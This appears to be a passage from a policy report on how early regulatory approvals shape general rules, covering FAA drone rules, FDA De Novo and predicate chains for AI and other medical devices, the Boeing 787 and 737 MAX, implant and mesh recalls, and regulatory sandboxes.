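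The proposal draws partly on a March 2022 committee report with more than 70 recommendations, according to the NBAA (2025), the trade association for business aviation. Amazon Prime Air and Wing sat on that committee, according to Drone Pilot Ground School (2026), a training company. Firms with one-off approvals therefore had a direct say in the general rule, as well as influence through their flight records. The committee had many other members, so membership does not show that these firms got what they wanted.

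The proposed right-of-way rules would also bind people who never applied for a drone approval. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Part 108 would require a pilot whose aircraft does not broadcast its position to give way to the drone (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Drones would still have to give way near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

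The proposed provisions resemble the waivers, most of which rely on other aircraft broadcasting their positions. Drone operators accepted a condition that they listen for ADS-B signals. As part of a general rule, that condition would give glider and crop-duster pilots a reason to buy equipment that broadcasts. The FAA could have proposed this without the waivers, because the 2022 committee had recommended something similar. But the many waivers that rely on ADS-B make it easier to argue that the method works, even though it was never designed to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026.

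Existing operators also have reason to worry about the transition to the new rules. The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond sight, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The firm reported that industry groups wanted grandfathering because they saw no clear transition for waiver holders. The trade association AUVSI also found the path for waiver holders unclear in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. Delivery and survey operations would move to Part 108 as their exemptions expired, according to *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), from the trade publisher Autonomy Global.

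Grandfathering would matter more under Part 108 than it did in 2016, when Part 107 was usually looser than the exemptions it replaced and holders lost little by switching. Industry experts quoted in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* think Part 108 would allow much less than some current approvals do, although operators have already made hundreds of thousands of flights over densely populated areas. The experts want the rule to permit at least as much as the waivers. Their firms have the most to lose, but they have a fair point about evidence, since a stricter rule would disregard the experience that the waivers were meant to provide.

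If the final rule includes such protection, the first firms could keep flying on terms that later entrants cannot get. Otherwise, the first firms may have to pay to redesign aircraft that the FAA has already approved. In either case, published requirements would help new entrants, who would no longer have to persuade the FAA from scratch.

The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but the text was not public at the time (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). Earlier forecasts, including the one in AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), had put publication in the first quarter of 2026. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. According to Ryan, the rule was still under review on 3 December.

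## Medical devices: statistical studies of first approvals and those that followed

When the FDA grants De Novo classification to a new kind of medical device, the same order sets the special controls that every later device of that type must meet, so one approval can become a general rule the same day. By contrast, the FAA needed nearly two years and a separate rulemaking to extend its drone exemptions to everyone. The FDA also has records of thousands of device approvals since the 1970s, so researchers can study them statistically.

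### How a De Novo decision becomes a rule

A 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, usually only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices usually file a 510(k) application to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which normally requires clinical trials. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a Class III device.

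Every device without a predicate originally went into Class III, however low its risk. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for De Novo classification instead. The applicant proposes special controls, and the FDA decides the final text and publishes it in the Code of Federal Regulations, without having to invite comments first. A device maker's competitors therefore usually see the controls only once they apply, whereas Joby's competitors could object to the draft criteria for its air taxi.

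A later maker then files a 510(k). It has to meet the special controls, show that its device has the same intended use as the predicate, and show that any difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question. The predicate can be the first device of the type or any later one.

### IDx-DR and its rivals

IDx, an Iowa company, developed IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. A clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software advises the doctor either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. In a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with the disease and 89.5% of those without it, The Hospitalist reported.

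The FDA authorized IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, 89 days after IDx applied on 12 January, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. That count excludes earlier discussions, because IDx-DR had Breakthrough status, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers while it develops a product. The decision created a new device type with IDx-DR as the predicate, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*.

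The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100, covers prescription software that uses "an adaptive algorithm to evaluate ophthalmic images" to screen for retinal diseases. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces it. Its special controls require the maker to:

- document and test the software on the basis of a hazard analysis, covering the algorithms, the cameras it needs, cybersecurity and component failures
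- provide clinical data on how often the results are right and wrong under the expected conditions of use, and how much they vary with the camera and the operator
- offer a training programme for the people who take the images, and test whether it works
- write a protocol that says how large a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness
- explain in the labelling how to use the device and how well it performed

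The controls set no minimum accuracy, but a rival still has to show equivalence to a predicate, so IDx's trial results work as an informal benchmark. They specify what a maker must test and leave the design of the algorithm open. This is closer to the outcome-based rule in the invented example of firms A and B, under which the pioneer pays for the first test and the follower benefits.

The FDA also defined the device type to cover any retinal disease or condition, although IDx had tested its software for only one. The FDA therefore wrote terms for products that nobody had submitted.

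Two rivals followed within five years. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS on 10 November 2022, under the same regulation and product code (FDA letter, 2022). IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, had to use the same route for its own update, which the FDA cleared in June 2022 (FDA, *IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022). AEYE and Digital Diagnostics both filed through the law firm Hogan Lovells, so a follower may be able to hire some of the expertise that the pioneer paid to acquire.

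Four of the five questions for tracing a rule to an approval are easy to answer here. The rule came with the approval, its terms are the approval's terms, the record names the product, and other firms must comply. The fifth, what would have happened without IDx's application, is uncertain. Another company would probably have applied within a few years, and the FDA would probably have asked for similar tests, so IDx's application mostly affected the rule's timing and exact wording.

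### Pioneers wait longer for approval

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School, compared first and later entrants using data on FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. Stern defined a pioneer as the first device in a new product code, a category the FDA uses to group devices. A conference version of the study, Stern (2014), compared each pioneer with the next firm's device in the same category.

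Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than followers, which implies review times of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Studies of drugs had found the reverse, with later drugs waiting longer for approval in the FDA data that Zucker, Carpenter and their co-authors analysed. Stern's explanation is that drugs are fairly uniform and have decades of settled testing practice, so even the first drug for a disease goes through a familiar procedure. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the first firm in a category often doesn't know which data to collect, while the reviewers don't know how to judge what it sends.

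Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. For example, the FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator in 1983, and from 1998 some modified models received a new product code. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reported that these models also took longer to approve, although the FDA had years of experience with defibrillators.

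When the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would assess the device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, across nine devices, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. FDAnews gave separate reductions of 6.6 months for drug-coated stents and 2.8 months for heart valves. The guidance may not account for the whole drop, because the FDA tends to publish it after learning how to assess a device, and that learning also speeds up reviews. Still, this is the best evidence in any of these fields that writing down the lessons of early approvals helps later firms.

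Small firms were rarer among pioneers than among followers. In earlier versions of the study, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers. FDAnews reported that small companies made up 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% in drugs. This fits the idea that a long and unpredictable review deters firms with little money, though small firms may also avoid new categories for other reasons, such as the cost of persuading doctors to use an unfamiliar device.

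Going first can still be profitable despite a longer review. Asked whether pioneers still gained from a period with the market to themselves, Stern (2013) answered "absolutely", but added that the review process shortens that period for devices and extends it for drugs.

Stern studied only high-risk devices, so the finding may not carry over to De Novo ones, though more recent figures are consistent with it. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 168 AI devices from 2024 and found a median review of 372 days for De Novo applications and 151 days for 510(k)s. The comparison is unadjusted and includes only nine De Novo devices. New kinds of device may also need longer scrutiny whoever submits them, so the gap doesn't measure how much time pioneers lost by going first.

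### What happens when a device type moves to lighter rules

The FDA sometimes moves a device type to a lower class after years of experience with it. Moving a type from Class III to Class II replaces separate approvals with shared special controls, so in a sense it turns one-off decisions into a standard, but it also loosens the requirements. Rogers studied moves from Class III to Class II and from Class II to Class I between 1980 and 2015.

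The method compares changes in each reclassified device type with changes in similar types that were not reclassified during the same period. Rogers used three comparison groups: types with similar earlier activity, types that treat similar ailments, and types that the FDA reclassified only later. Before reclassification, the reclassified and comparison types followed similar trends, which makes it more credible that reclassification caused the later differences. The table gives the main results.

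| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Device types moved | 12 | 56 |
| Patents | 140% to 337% more, depending on the comparison | 62% more, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | 600% more in FDA submissions | 72% more in patent records |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Reported hospitalisations | No consistent change, but a possible rise | 61% to 71% lower |

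The 600% rise starts from a very low base. An average of 0.1 new firms a year had entered each device type, so the rise is from one newcomer a decade to about one every 17 months. Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by roughly 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Rogers concludes that knowledge of how to deal with the regulator stays inside firms, which gives experienced companies an advantage under strict rules.

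Shared controls therefore seem to open markets that individual approvals had kept nearly closed. But moving a device to Class II also reduces the evidence a firm needs, and Rogers's data cannot separate the effect of shared written terms from the effect of easier ones.

Serious incidents fell after devices moved to Class I, and Rogers credits legal liability. Courts had often treated compliance with FDA rules as a defence when injured patients sued, and firms lost that defence along with the rules. Large firms, which have assets to lose, improved safety most. Serious incidents showed no consistent change after moves to Class II, where the defence stayed in place. However, the preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations, and with only 12 device types a real increase could easily be statistically insignificant.

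The effect of reclassification also depended on the device type's age. Rogers estimates that moving a type to Class II stops making it less safe once it has been on the market for about 30 years. For moves to Class I, the figure is 63 years. The exact ages mean little because they come from straight lines fitted to a small number of cases, but the direction is plausible, since firms and regulators need time to find out how a product fails. This is a concern for De Novo classification, which puts new types in Class II. However, every type in Rogers's sample dates from before 1997, so none came through De Novo, and the study cannot show how those types have fared.

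Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, took a more favourable view of testing before sale. They compared the United States with the European Union, which then required less testing, and found patterns consistent with the stricter US requirements producing valuable learning. In their model, US policy was about as good as any alternative, and the EU would have gained from more testing.

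Private data can also delay the move to common requirements. According to Rogers, the FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to Class II, in 1994, largely because it relied on manufacturers' proprietary data. The agency could not readily use the lessons from the first approvals to write a rule for all manufacturers.

### Family trees of AI devices

AI devices show how far the terms of a few first approvals can spread. The FDA's list contained 1,614 of them in September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. In the latest year the FDA added 157 devices by 510(k) and three by De Novo. The list is incomplete, and other counts differ, because the agency adds devices late and finds them by searching public summaries for AI terms.

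*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk et al., 2024) traced 98 radiology tools back through their predicates. All 67 triage tools, which move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, went back to a single De Novo device from Viz.AI. All 25 tools that help with diagnosis went back to two, QuantX for breast lesions and OsteoDetect for bone fractures.

A device's function often differed from that of its predicate. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, cited the fracture detector OsteoDetect as its predicate, and then became the most common predicate for later breast software. EchoGo Pro, which detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound, claimed equivalence to a tool for breast ultrasound. Youssef and colleagues see these as mismatches with the original approval. However, the regulation created through OsteoDetect's approval covers lesions and other findings as well as fractures. The FDA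 had defined a broad device type based on a narrow product, as it did with IDx-DR, so the later clearances were probably within the rules. They still raise a safety concern, because experience with broken wrists reveals little about how software fails on mammograms. Some metal hips and surgical mesh reached patients through similar chains of predicates.

In 2024, AI devices rarely cited the pioneers directly. Almarie and colleagues found that the median predicate was 2.2 years old and that only four of the 141 predicates had come through De Novo. Only 14 were cited by more than one new device that year. Each cleared follower can become the next firm's predicate, so a pioneer does not control access to its market for long. The drawback is that small differences can add up over several generations, even though each device resembles the one before it.

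According to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 could trace their origin to a device without AI in the first generation. For these products, the rules that became binding were ones the FDA had written for older technology.

These clearances have produced less safety knowledge than their number might suggest. The public summaries for 56 of the 98 radiology tools did not explain how the maker determined the correct answer for each image, and only one maker gave access to its training data. A rival can read the special controls and the predicate's summary but often can't learn how the earlier software was built or where it went wrong. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 devices to registered prospective trials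 and cites reliance on predicates as one reason.

### Do first firms write rules to burden their rivals?

Consultants often present the De Novo route as a commercial opportunity because the applicant proposes the special controls. The first applicant can suggest tests that it has already passed and that competitors will find expensive, raising their costs while appearing to be concerned with safety.

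No published study appears to have tested how often the FDA adopts the controls that applicants propose. The obvious method would be to compare the proposed controls with the adopted ones, but the agency publishes a summary of its decision and not the original request, so the available evidence is indirect.

The FDA granted the Viz.AI and IDx-DR requests within two months of each other in early 2018, so the two can be roughly compared. By October 2023, 67 more devices of the triage type had followed, some from the same firms, while the retinal type had two rival companies. The retinal controls may have kept firms out because they require clinical data under the expected conditions of use. But the FDA had a good safety reason to ask for more from IDx-DR, whatever IDx proposed. IDx-DR gives a result without a specialist looking at the image, while a triage tool only changes the order in which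 a radiologist reads scans. Demand also differs, since hospitals need triage tools for many conditions.

Other findings weigh against the claim as a general pattern. If writing the rules gave firms a large advantage, more of them should want to go first. But Stern found that pioneers wait longer for approval, and Mesko's figures show that very few De Novo requests succeed. This is weak evidence, since most new products have a predicate and don't need De Novo. A pioneer also has to meet its own controls whenever it files for a new version, so it has a reason not to make them too burdensome.

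Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, found that firms' labour productivity rose when they brought AI devices to market, and kept rising with each further device. Profit margins rose less, and not in every version of the analysis. They think this is because competitors entered and pushed down prices. They did not compare pioneers with followers, but lasting protection from competition would normally raise margins.

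Individual firms may still have succeeded in raising their rivals' costs. A proper study would take all De Novo device types, score how much clinical evidence their controls require, and check whether stricter types attract fewer followers after allowing for risk and market size. It could also check whether, before applying, the first applicant had completed the tests those controls require.

### Generative AI and changes at the FDA

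The FDA ran a pilot for vetting software companies instead of individual products, but it still reviews AI devices one by one. It has made updates easier through predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get approval in advance for specified changes to its algorithm. The agency finalised guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. When a device with a plan serves as a predicate, a later applicant must compare its product with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not the updated one. The benchmark for new devices can therefore lag behind the predicate's current version.

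In July 2025 the FDA said it would look for ways to mark devices that contain large language models, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. It encouraged makers to mention these models in their public summaries, which would make it easier to trace which approvals later products build on.

No authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026, according to Mesko. The FDA has, however, cleared products built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. One is DeepHealth's chest X-ray software (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), which marks suspected abnormalities but does not write text.

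That may soon change, because two companies are developing software that drafts radiology reports. Aidoc announced Breakthrough status for its product in June 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), and its rival Harrison.ai announced the same status in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Breakthrough status is not an approval, but if either product goes through De Novo, the first to succeed will set the requirements for the other.

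The FDA is also working on general terms for generative AI devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risk, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants it refined, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access for patients and discourage investment. AI is also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

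Writing the guidance first gives rivals a chance to comment before the first approval, which IDx's competitors did not have. But if the FDA approves Aidoc's or Harrison.ai's product before it finishes the guidance, the special controls set for that product will bind later makers of the same type of device, and the guidance will have to take them into account.

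## Accident and recall findings on early approvals that were wrong

When the terms of a first approval become requirements for later products, a mistake in that approval can spread to those products. If the regulator accepts a wrong assumption, later applicants may rely on it without testing it again, and the regulator may have no practical way to stop them when someone discovers the mistake. Investigators have reconstructed how this happened with two Boeing aircraft, and researchers have done the same for hip implants and surgical mesh.

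### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013 cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The lithium-ion battery that started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, had caught fire. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after the failure of its main battery, which was the same model. The FAA grounded US 787s that day.

The FAA had written special conditions for these batteries because its general rules did not cover lithium-ion technology. The nine conditions took effect in November 2007. One of them said the design must "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which engineers call thermal runaway. The condition covered the right hazard, but Boeing and the FAA accepted weak evidence that the battery met it, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014),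 a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA.

One piece of evidence was a test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, drove a nail through one of its eight cells to cause a short circuit. That cell released smoke but the others did not, so Boeing concluded that a failure in one cell would not spread. GS Yuasa ran the test once, on a preproduction battery, at about the temperature of a normal flight instead of the battery's 70°C limit. It also left out the electrical grounding the battery would have in an aircraft.

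After the fires, Japanese investigators ran a similar test on three batteries. The failure spread in the two that were grounded and connected to a charger, but not in the ungrounded one. In the NTSB's tests, it spread through an ungrounded battery at 70°C but not through a grounded one at normal temperature. The result depended on the set-up, so a single test could not show whether a failure would spread.

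The other piece of evidence was a failure rate that GS Yuasa estimated from about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. Boeing then predicted that a 787 battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the two batteries failed, so the observed rate was nearly 400 times the predicted one. The NTSB accepted the statistical method as normal practice, but found no documented comparison between industrial use and use in an aircraft, where cells also go through changes in altitude.

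Boeing had also given the battery the same temperature limit as the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. Tests after the fires showed that the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 62°C, 8°C below that limit. The new approval therefore included a limit carried over from an older technology without a suitable test.

Neither the Boeing staff authorised to act for the FAA nor the FAA's own engineers caught the problem when they reviewed the safety assessment. The assessment never stated the assumption that a failure would not spread, and no document linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests behind it. Yet researchers working on car batteries for the US Department of Energy had found by 2000 that an internal short circuit could spread between cells, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014). The FAA had relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to choose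 the tests. In January 2007, three months before it published the draft special conditions, it approved a test plan that did not include a short-circuit test.

### From one battery to others

The FAA applied the same special conditions to lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 777, the Boeing 737NG and the Airbus A380. It agreed with each applicant separately on how to show compliance, so the wording spread to other aircraft without a common test. The NTSB concluded that these methods might also have missed the danger of internal short circuits and asked the FAA to check batteries already in service. The NTSB did not report any similar failures on those aircraft.

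An industry standard for rechargeable lithium batteries in aircraft had a related weakness. In 2006 the FAA set up a committee to write it, with members including Boeing, GS Yuasa and Thales, the French company that designed the part of the 787's power system that included the batteries. The committee published the standard, DO-311, in 2008, and the FAA accepted it as a way to meet the special conditions. It included tests of abused batteries but did not cover everything about how a battery is installed in an aircraft, so a later applicant could follow it and still miss the problem that appeared in the 787.

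After the fires, Boeing put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes another battery event in January 2014, on a 787 with the new design at Tokyo's Narita airport, where a technician saw white smoke under the fuselage. The redesign had not stopped one cell from venting, but it had limited the damage, and the failure did not spread.

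The wording of the special conditions changed much less than the tests. The FAA's *Special conditions* (2022) still requires lithium batteries to "prevent the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrollable increases in temperature or pressure". The important change came in the 2017 revision of the industry standard, DO-311A, which added a test in which the maker forces cells into thermal runaway and checks that the battery contains the effects.

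In June 2026, the FAA proposed writing frequently used special conditions into its general rules. That would give everyone the same written requirements, but a sound requirement still fails if the accepted test for it is poor. The FAA would therefore need to examine the test methods as well as the wording of the rules.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017 as the twelfth new version of the 737, a design it first approved in 1967.

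The changed product rule sets which requirements apply to a new version of an approved aircraft. The parts that change, and the parts those changes affect, must normally meet the latest requirements. The maker can meet an older requirement instead if the change is not significant, the part is unaffected, or the latest requirement would add little safety or be impractical. The rule is a form of grandfathering, except that it protects new aircraft built to an old design as well as existing ones.

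The 737 MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft's angle sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review of changes. Yet both crashes appear to have involved the sensors and MCAS acting together, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

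The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It thought the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effects and with how pilots would respond. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding that a design was too old to support modern safety requirements. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine parts that affect a change, which would have included the sensors.

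MCAS was new, so the age of the 737 cannot explain every mistake. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. One of its test pilots took ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A new aircraft could have had the same problem, because the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times was also out of date.

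The report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was more critical than the international panel's. After the first crash, an internal FAA review found no breach of the rules. The committee's report treats this as proof that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed", since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. It also blames pressure to compete with Airbus, concealment by Boeing and weak FAA oversight. Both inquiries concluded that complying with the rules did not make the aircraft safe.

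The rule also gives established manufacturers an advantage. Boeing had been considering an all-new aircraft, but in 2011, after American Airlines prepared to order from Airbus, it chose to update the 737, which saved time and money. Airbus was doing much the same with its A320neo, so both companies had an advantage over any newcomer, which would have no old certificate to build on.

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened oversight of the FAA's delegation of work to manufacturers, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*. The act also required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. One provision limited grandfathering by barring the FAA from certifying any airliner after 2022 without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. The MAX met only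 part of the latest alerting rule, and Boeing was still seeking approval for two more versions of the plane. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for those versions and required other safety improvements instead.

The changed product rule took longer to revise. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024) includes a section on reforming it, and according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. That deadline was more than six years after the second crash.

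### Hip implants and surgical mesh

Clearing medical devices by comparison with a predicate can carry a design forward for decades without anyone testing it in patients.

"The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant" (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced DePuy's ASR XL, which had a metal ball moving in a metal socket, back through its predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearing new ones. Its ancestry spanned more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 different socket parts. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% after ten years.

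In "Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse", Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) traced 61 mesh devices back to two products, Mersilene Mesh from 1985 and the ProteGen Sling from 1996. Surgeons used these meshes to support organs that had dropped out of place. The researchers found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time the FDA cleared them. The first randomised trials appeared a median of five years later.

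In 2012 the FDA ordered makers to study the safety of their meshes. Of 119 orders, 79 ended with the maker taking the device off the market and 26 with the maker changing its stated use. Only seven studies, covering 11 orders, were recruiting patients. Some makers may have left the market because of lawsuits or falling sales, but few were willing to produce the missing evidence once the FDA demanded it.

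In the 787 case, unlike the hip and mesh cases, GS Yuasa ran a test that others could repeat and criticise, though it was a poor one. The early mesh products had no trial whose assumptions a reviewer could check. Each clearance added another marketed device to the chain without adding clinical evidence.

### Withdrawing an approval and changing the rule

Regulators and makers often stopped the faulty product fairly quickly, but the rule or test that had let it through lasted much longer, as the table shows.

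| Product | How sales or flights stopped | What happened to the rule or test |
|---|---|---|
| 787 battery | FAA grounded US aircraft 9 days after the first fire | Industry committee added a runaway test in 2017 |
| 737 MAX | FAA grounded US aircraft about 4½ months after the first crash | FAA aimed to update the changed product rule by the end of 2025 |
| ASR XL hip | DePuy recalled it in 2010 | FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal hips from 2016 |
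| ProteGen Sling | Maker recalled it in 1999 | FDA moved mesh for prolapse to its strictest class in 2016 |

The 737 MAX shows that the power to withdraw an approval is not enough to prevent accidents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

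For devices, the law made it harder to withdraw an approval as a precedent. A product stops being a valid predicate if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds that it breaks the law. A voluntary recall does not have that effect, and companies start almost all recalls themselves. Makers could therefore still cite the ProteGen Sling as a predicate after its recall.

According to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), the FDA also rarely used its stronger powers. The only type of device it had banned was artificial hair fibres, in 1983. Congress had expected the agency to review high-risk types already on sale in 1976 and to require full approval for those that needed it. In 2014 about two dozen types, including some metal-on-metal hips, were still awaiting a decision and still reaching the market through comparison with earlier devices.

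Shapiro, a lawyer who advises industry, defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices. He argues that the 1976 law was unworkable and that the leftover high-risk types are a transitional problem, so we can learn little from them about how clearance works for ordinary devices. This is a fair point about the hips but not about prolapse mesh, which the FDA treated as moderate-risk until 2016.

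### How common such mistakes are

Investigators study approvals that failed, so their findings cannot show how often early approvals are wrong. The 787 fleet was grounded because of its battery, but the aircraft also had special conditions on 13 other subjects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that airliners worldwide had averaged about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, under the same certification system that approved the MAX. Still, a good accident record cannot show that every approval was sound, since some hazards take years to appear. The MAX was in service for 17 months before its first crash.

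Medical device recalls allow a better comparison because researchers can also count the devices that makers did not recall. Recalls measure harm imperfectly, since they can involve anything from a corrected label to a product that may kill. In "Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process", Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of these, 80 involved devices cleared by comparison and 21 devices with full approval.

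Clearance looks less risky once those numbers are adjusted for how many devices go through it. According to Shapiro, about 98% of devices that the FDA reviews before sale are cleared by comparison. If that share also held during the study period, serious recalls were more than ten times as frequent, per device, among fully approved devices. Dubin and colleagues (2021) found a smaller gap in the same direction: between 2008 and 2017, 10.7% of 28,246 cleared devices had a recall, compared with 27.1% of 310 fully approved ones. But full approval is for riskier products, such as heart valves, so neither study shows that stricter review makes devices less safe.

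"Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations" (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on the problem of copied mistakes. The study compared cleared devices that had a serious recall between 2017 and 2021 with similar devices that did not. Among the recalled devices with identifiable predicates, 56 of 127 (44%) had a predicate with a serious recall of its own. This was 6.4 times the rate in the comparison group, which implies a rate of about 7% for that group.

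This is the strongest statistical evidence that problems pass down a chain of devices, but it does not prove that the predicate caused the later recall. Some types of device, such as drug pumps, are risky whichever predicate the maker cites. Firms also often cite their own earlier products, so the same factory or software could explain both recalls.

The ratio also makes the risk for any one device look larger than it is. Kadakia and colleagues found 156 seriously recalled devices over five years, and the FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year, so about 1% is a reasonable base rate for serious recalls. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 cleared devices would have a serious recall, and 44 of those would have a recalled predicate. About 690 of the other 9,900 would also have a recalled predicate. The chance of a serious recall would be about 6% with a recalled predicate and 0.6% without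 one.

On these rough figures, refusing every device with a recalled predicate would block about 16 devices that had no serious recall for every one that did. It would make more sense to require a new test of whatever failed in the predicate. For a device descended from the ProteGen Sling, that would have meant a clinical study before clearance, when the maker still had a reason to pay for it.

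## Evaluations of regulatory sandboxes and pilot programmes

Regulatory sandboxes let a few firms try a new product on a small scale, so that the regulator can look for mistakes before others depend on its approval. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) admitted the first firms to its sandbox for financial technology in November 2016, and the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covers 73 such schemes in 57 countries. Governments now run similar trials for AI. Evaluations often mix the question of whether the firms did well with the question of whether the regulator then changed its rules for everyone. Researchers have studied the first question much more carefully.

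### How a sandbox works

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes four steps in the FCA's scheme. A firm applies, and the FCA selects it if its product is a genuine innovation, would benefit UK consumers and needs the regulator's support. A case officer then helps the firm design a test and complete its paperwork. During the test, the firm sells to a limited set of customers under a restricted authorisation and reports regularly to the FCA. After six months it submits a final report and leaves. It can then apply for permanent authorisation, agree with the FCA that it needs none, or rethink its business.

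Other regulators waive particular requirements, give individual guidance, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. According to the World Bank, 52% of surveyed regulators waived the full licence during a test but required it at the end. Many also cap the number of customers or transactions. Tests last from two weeks to two years.

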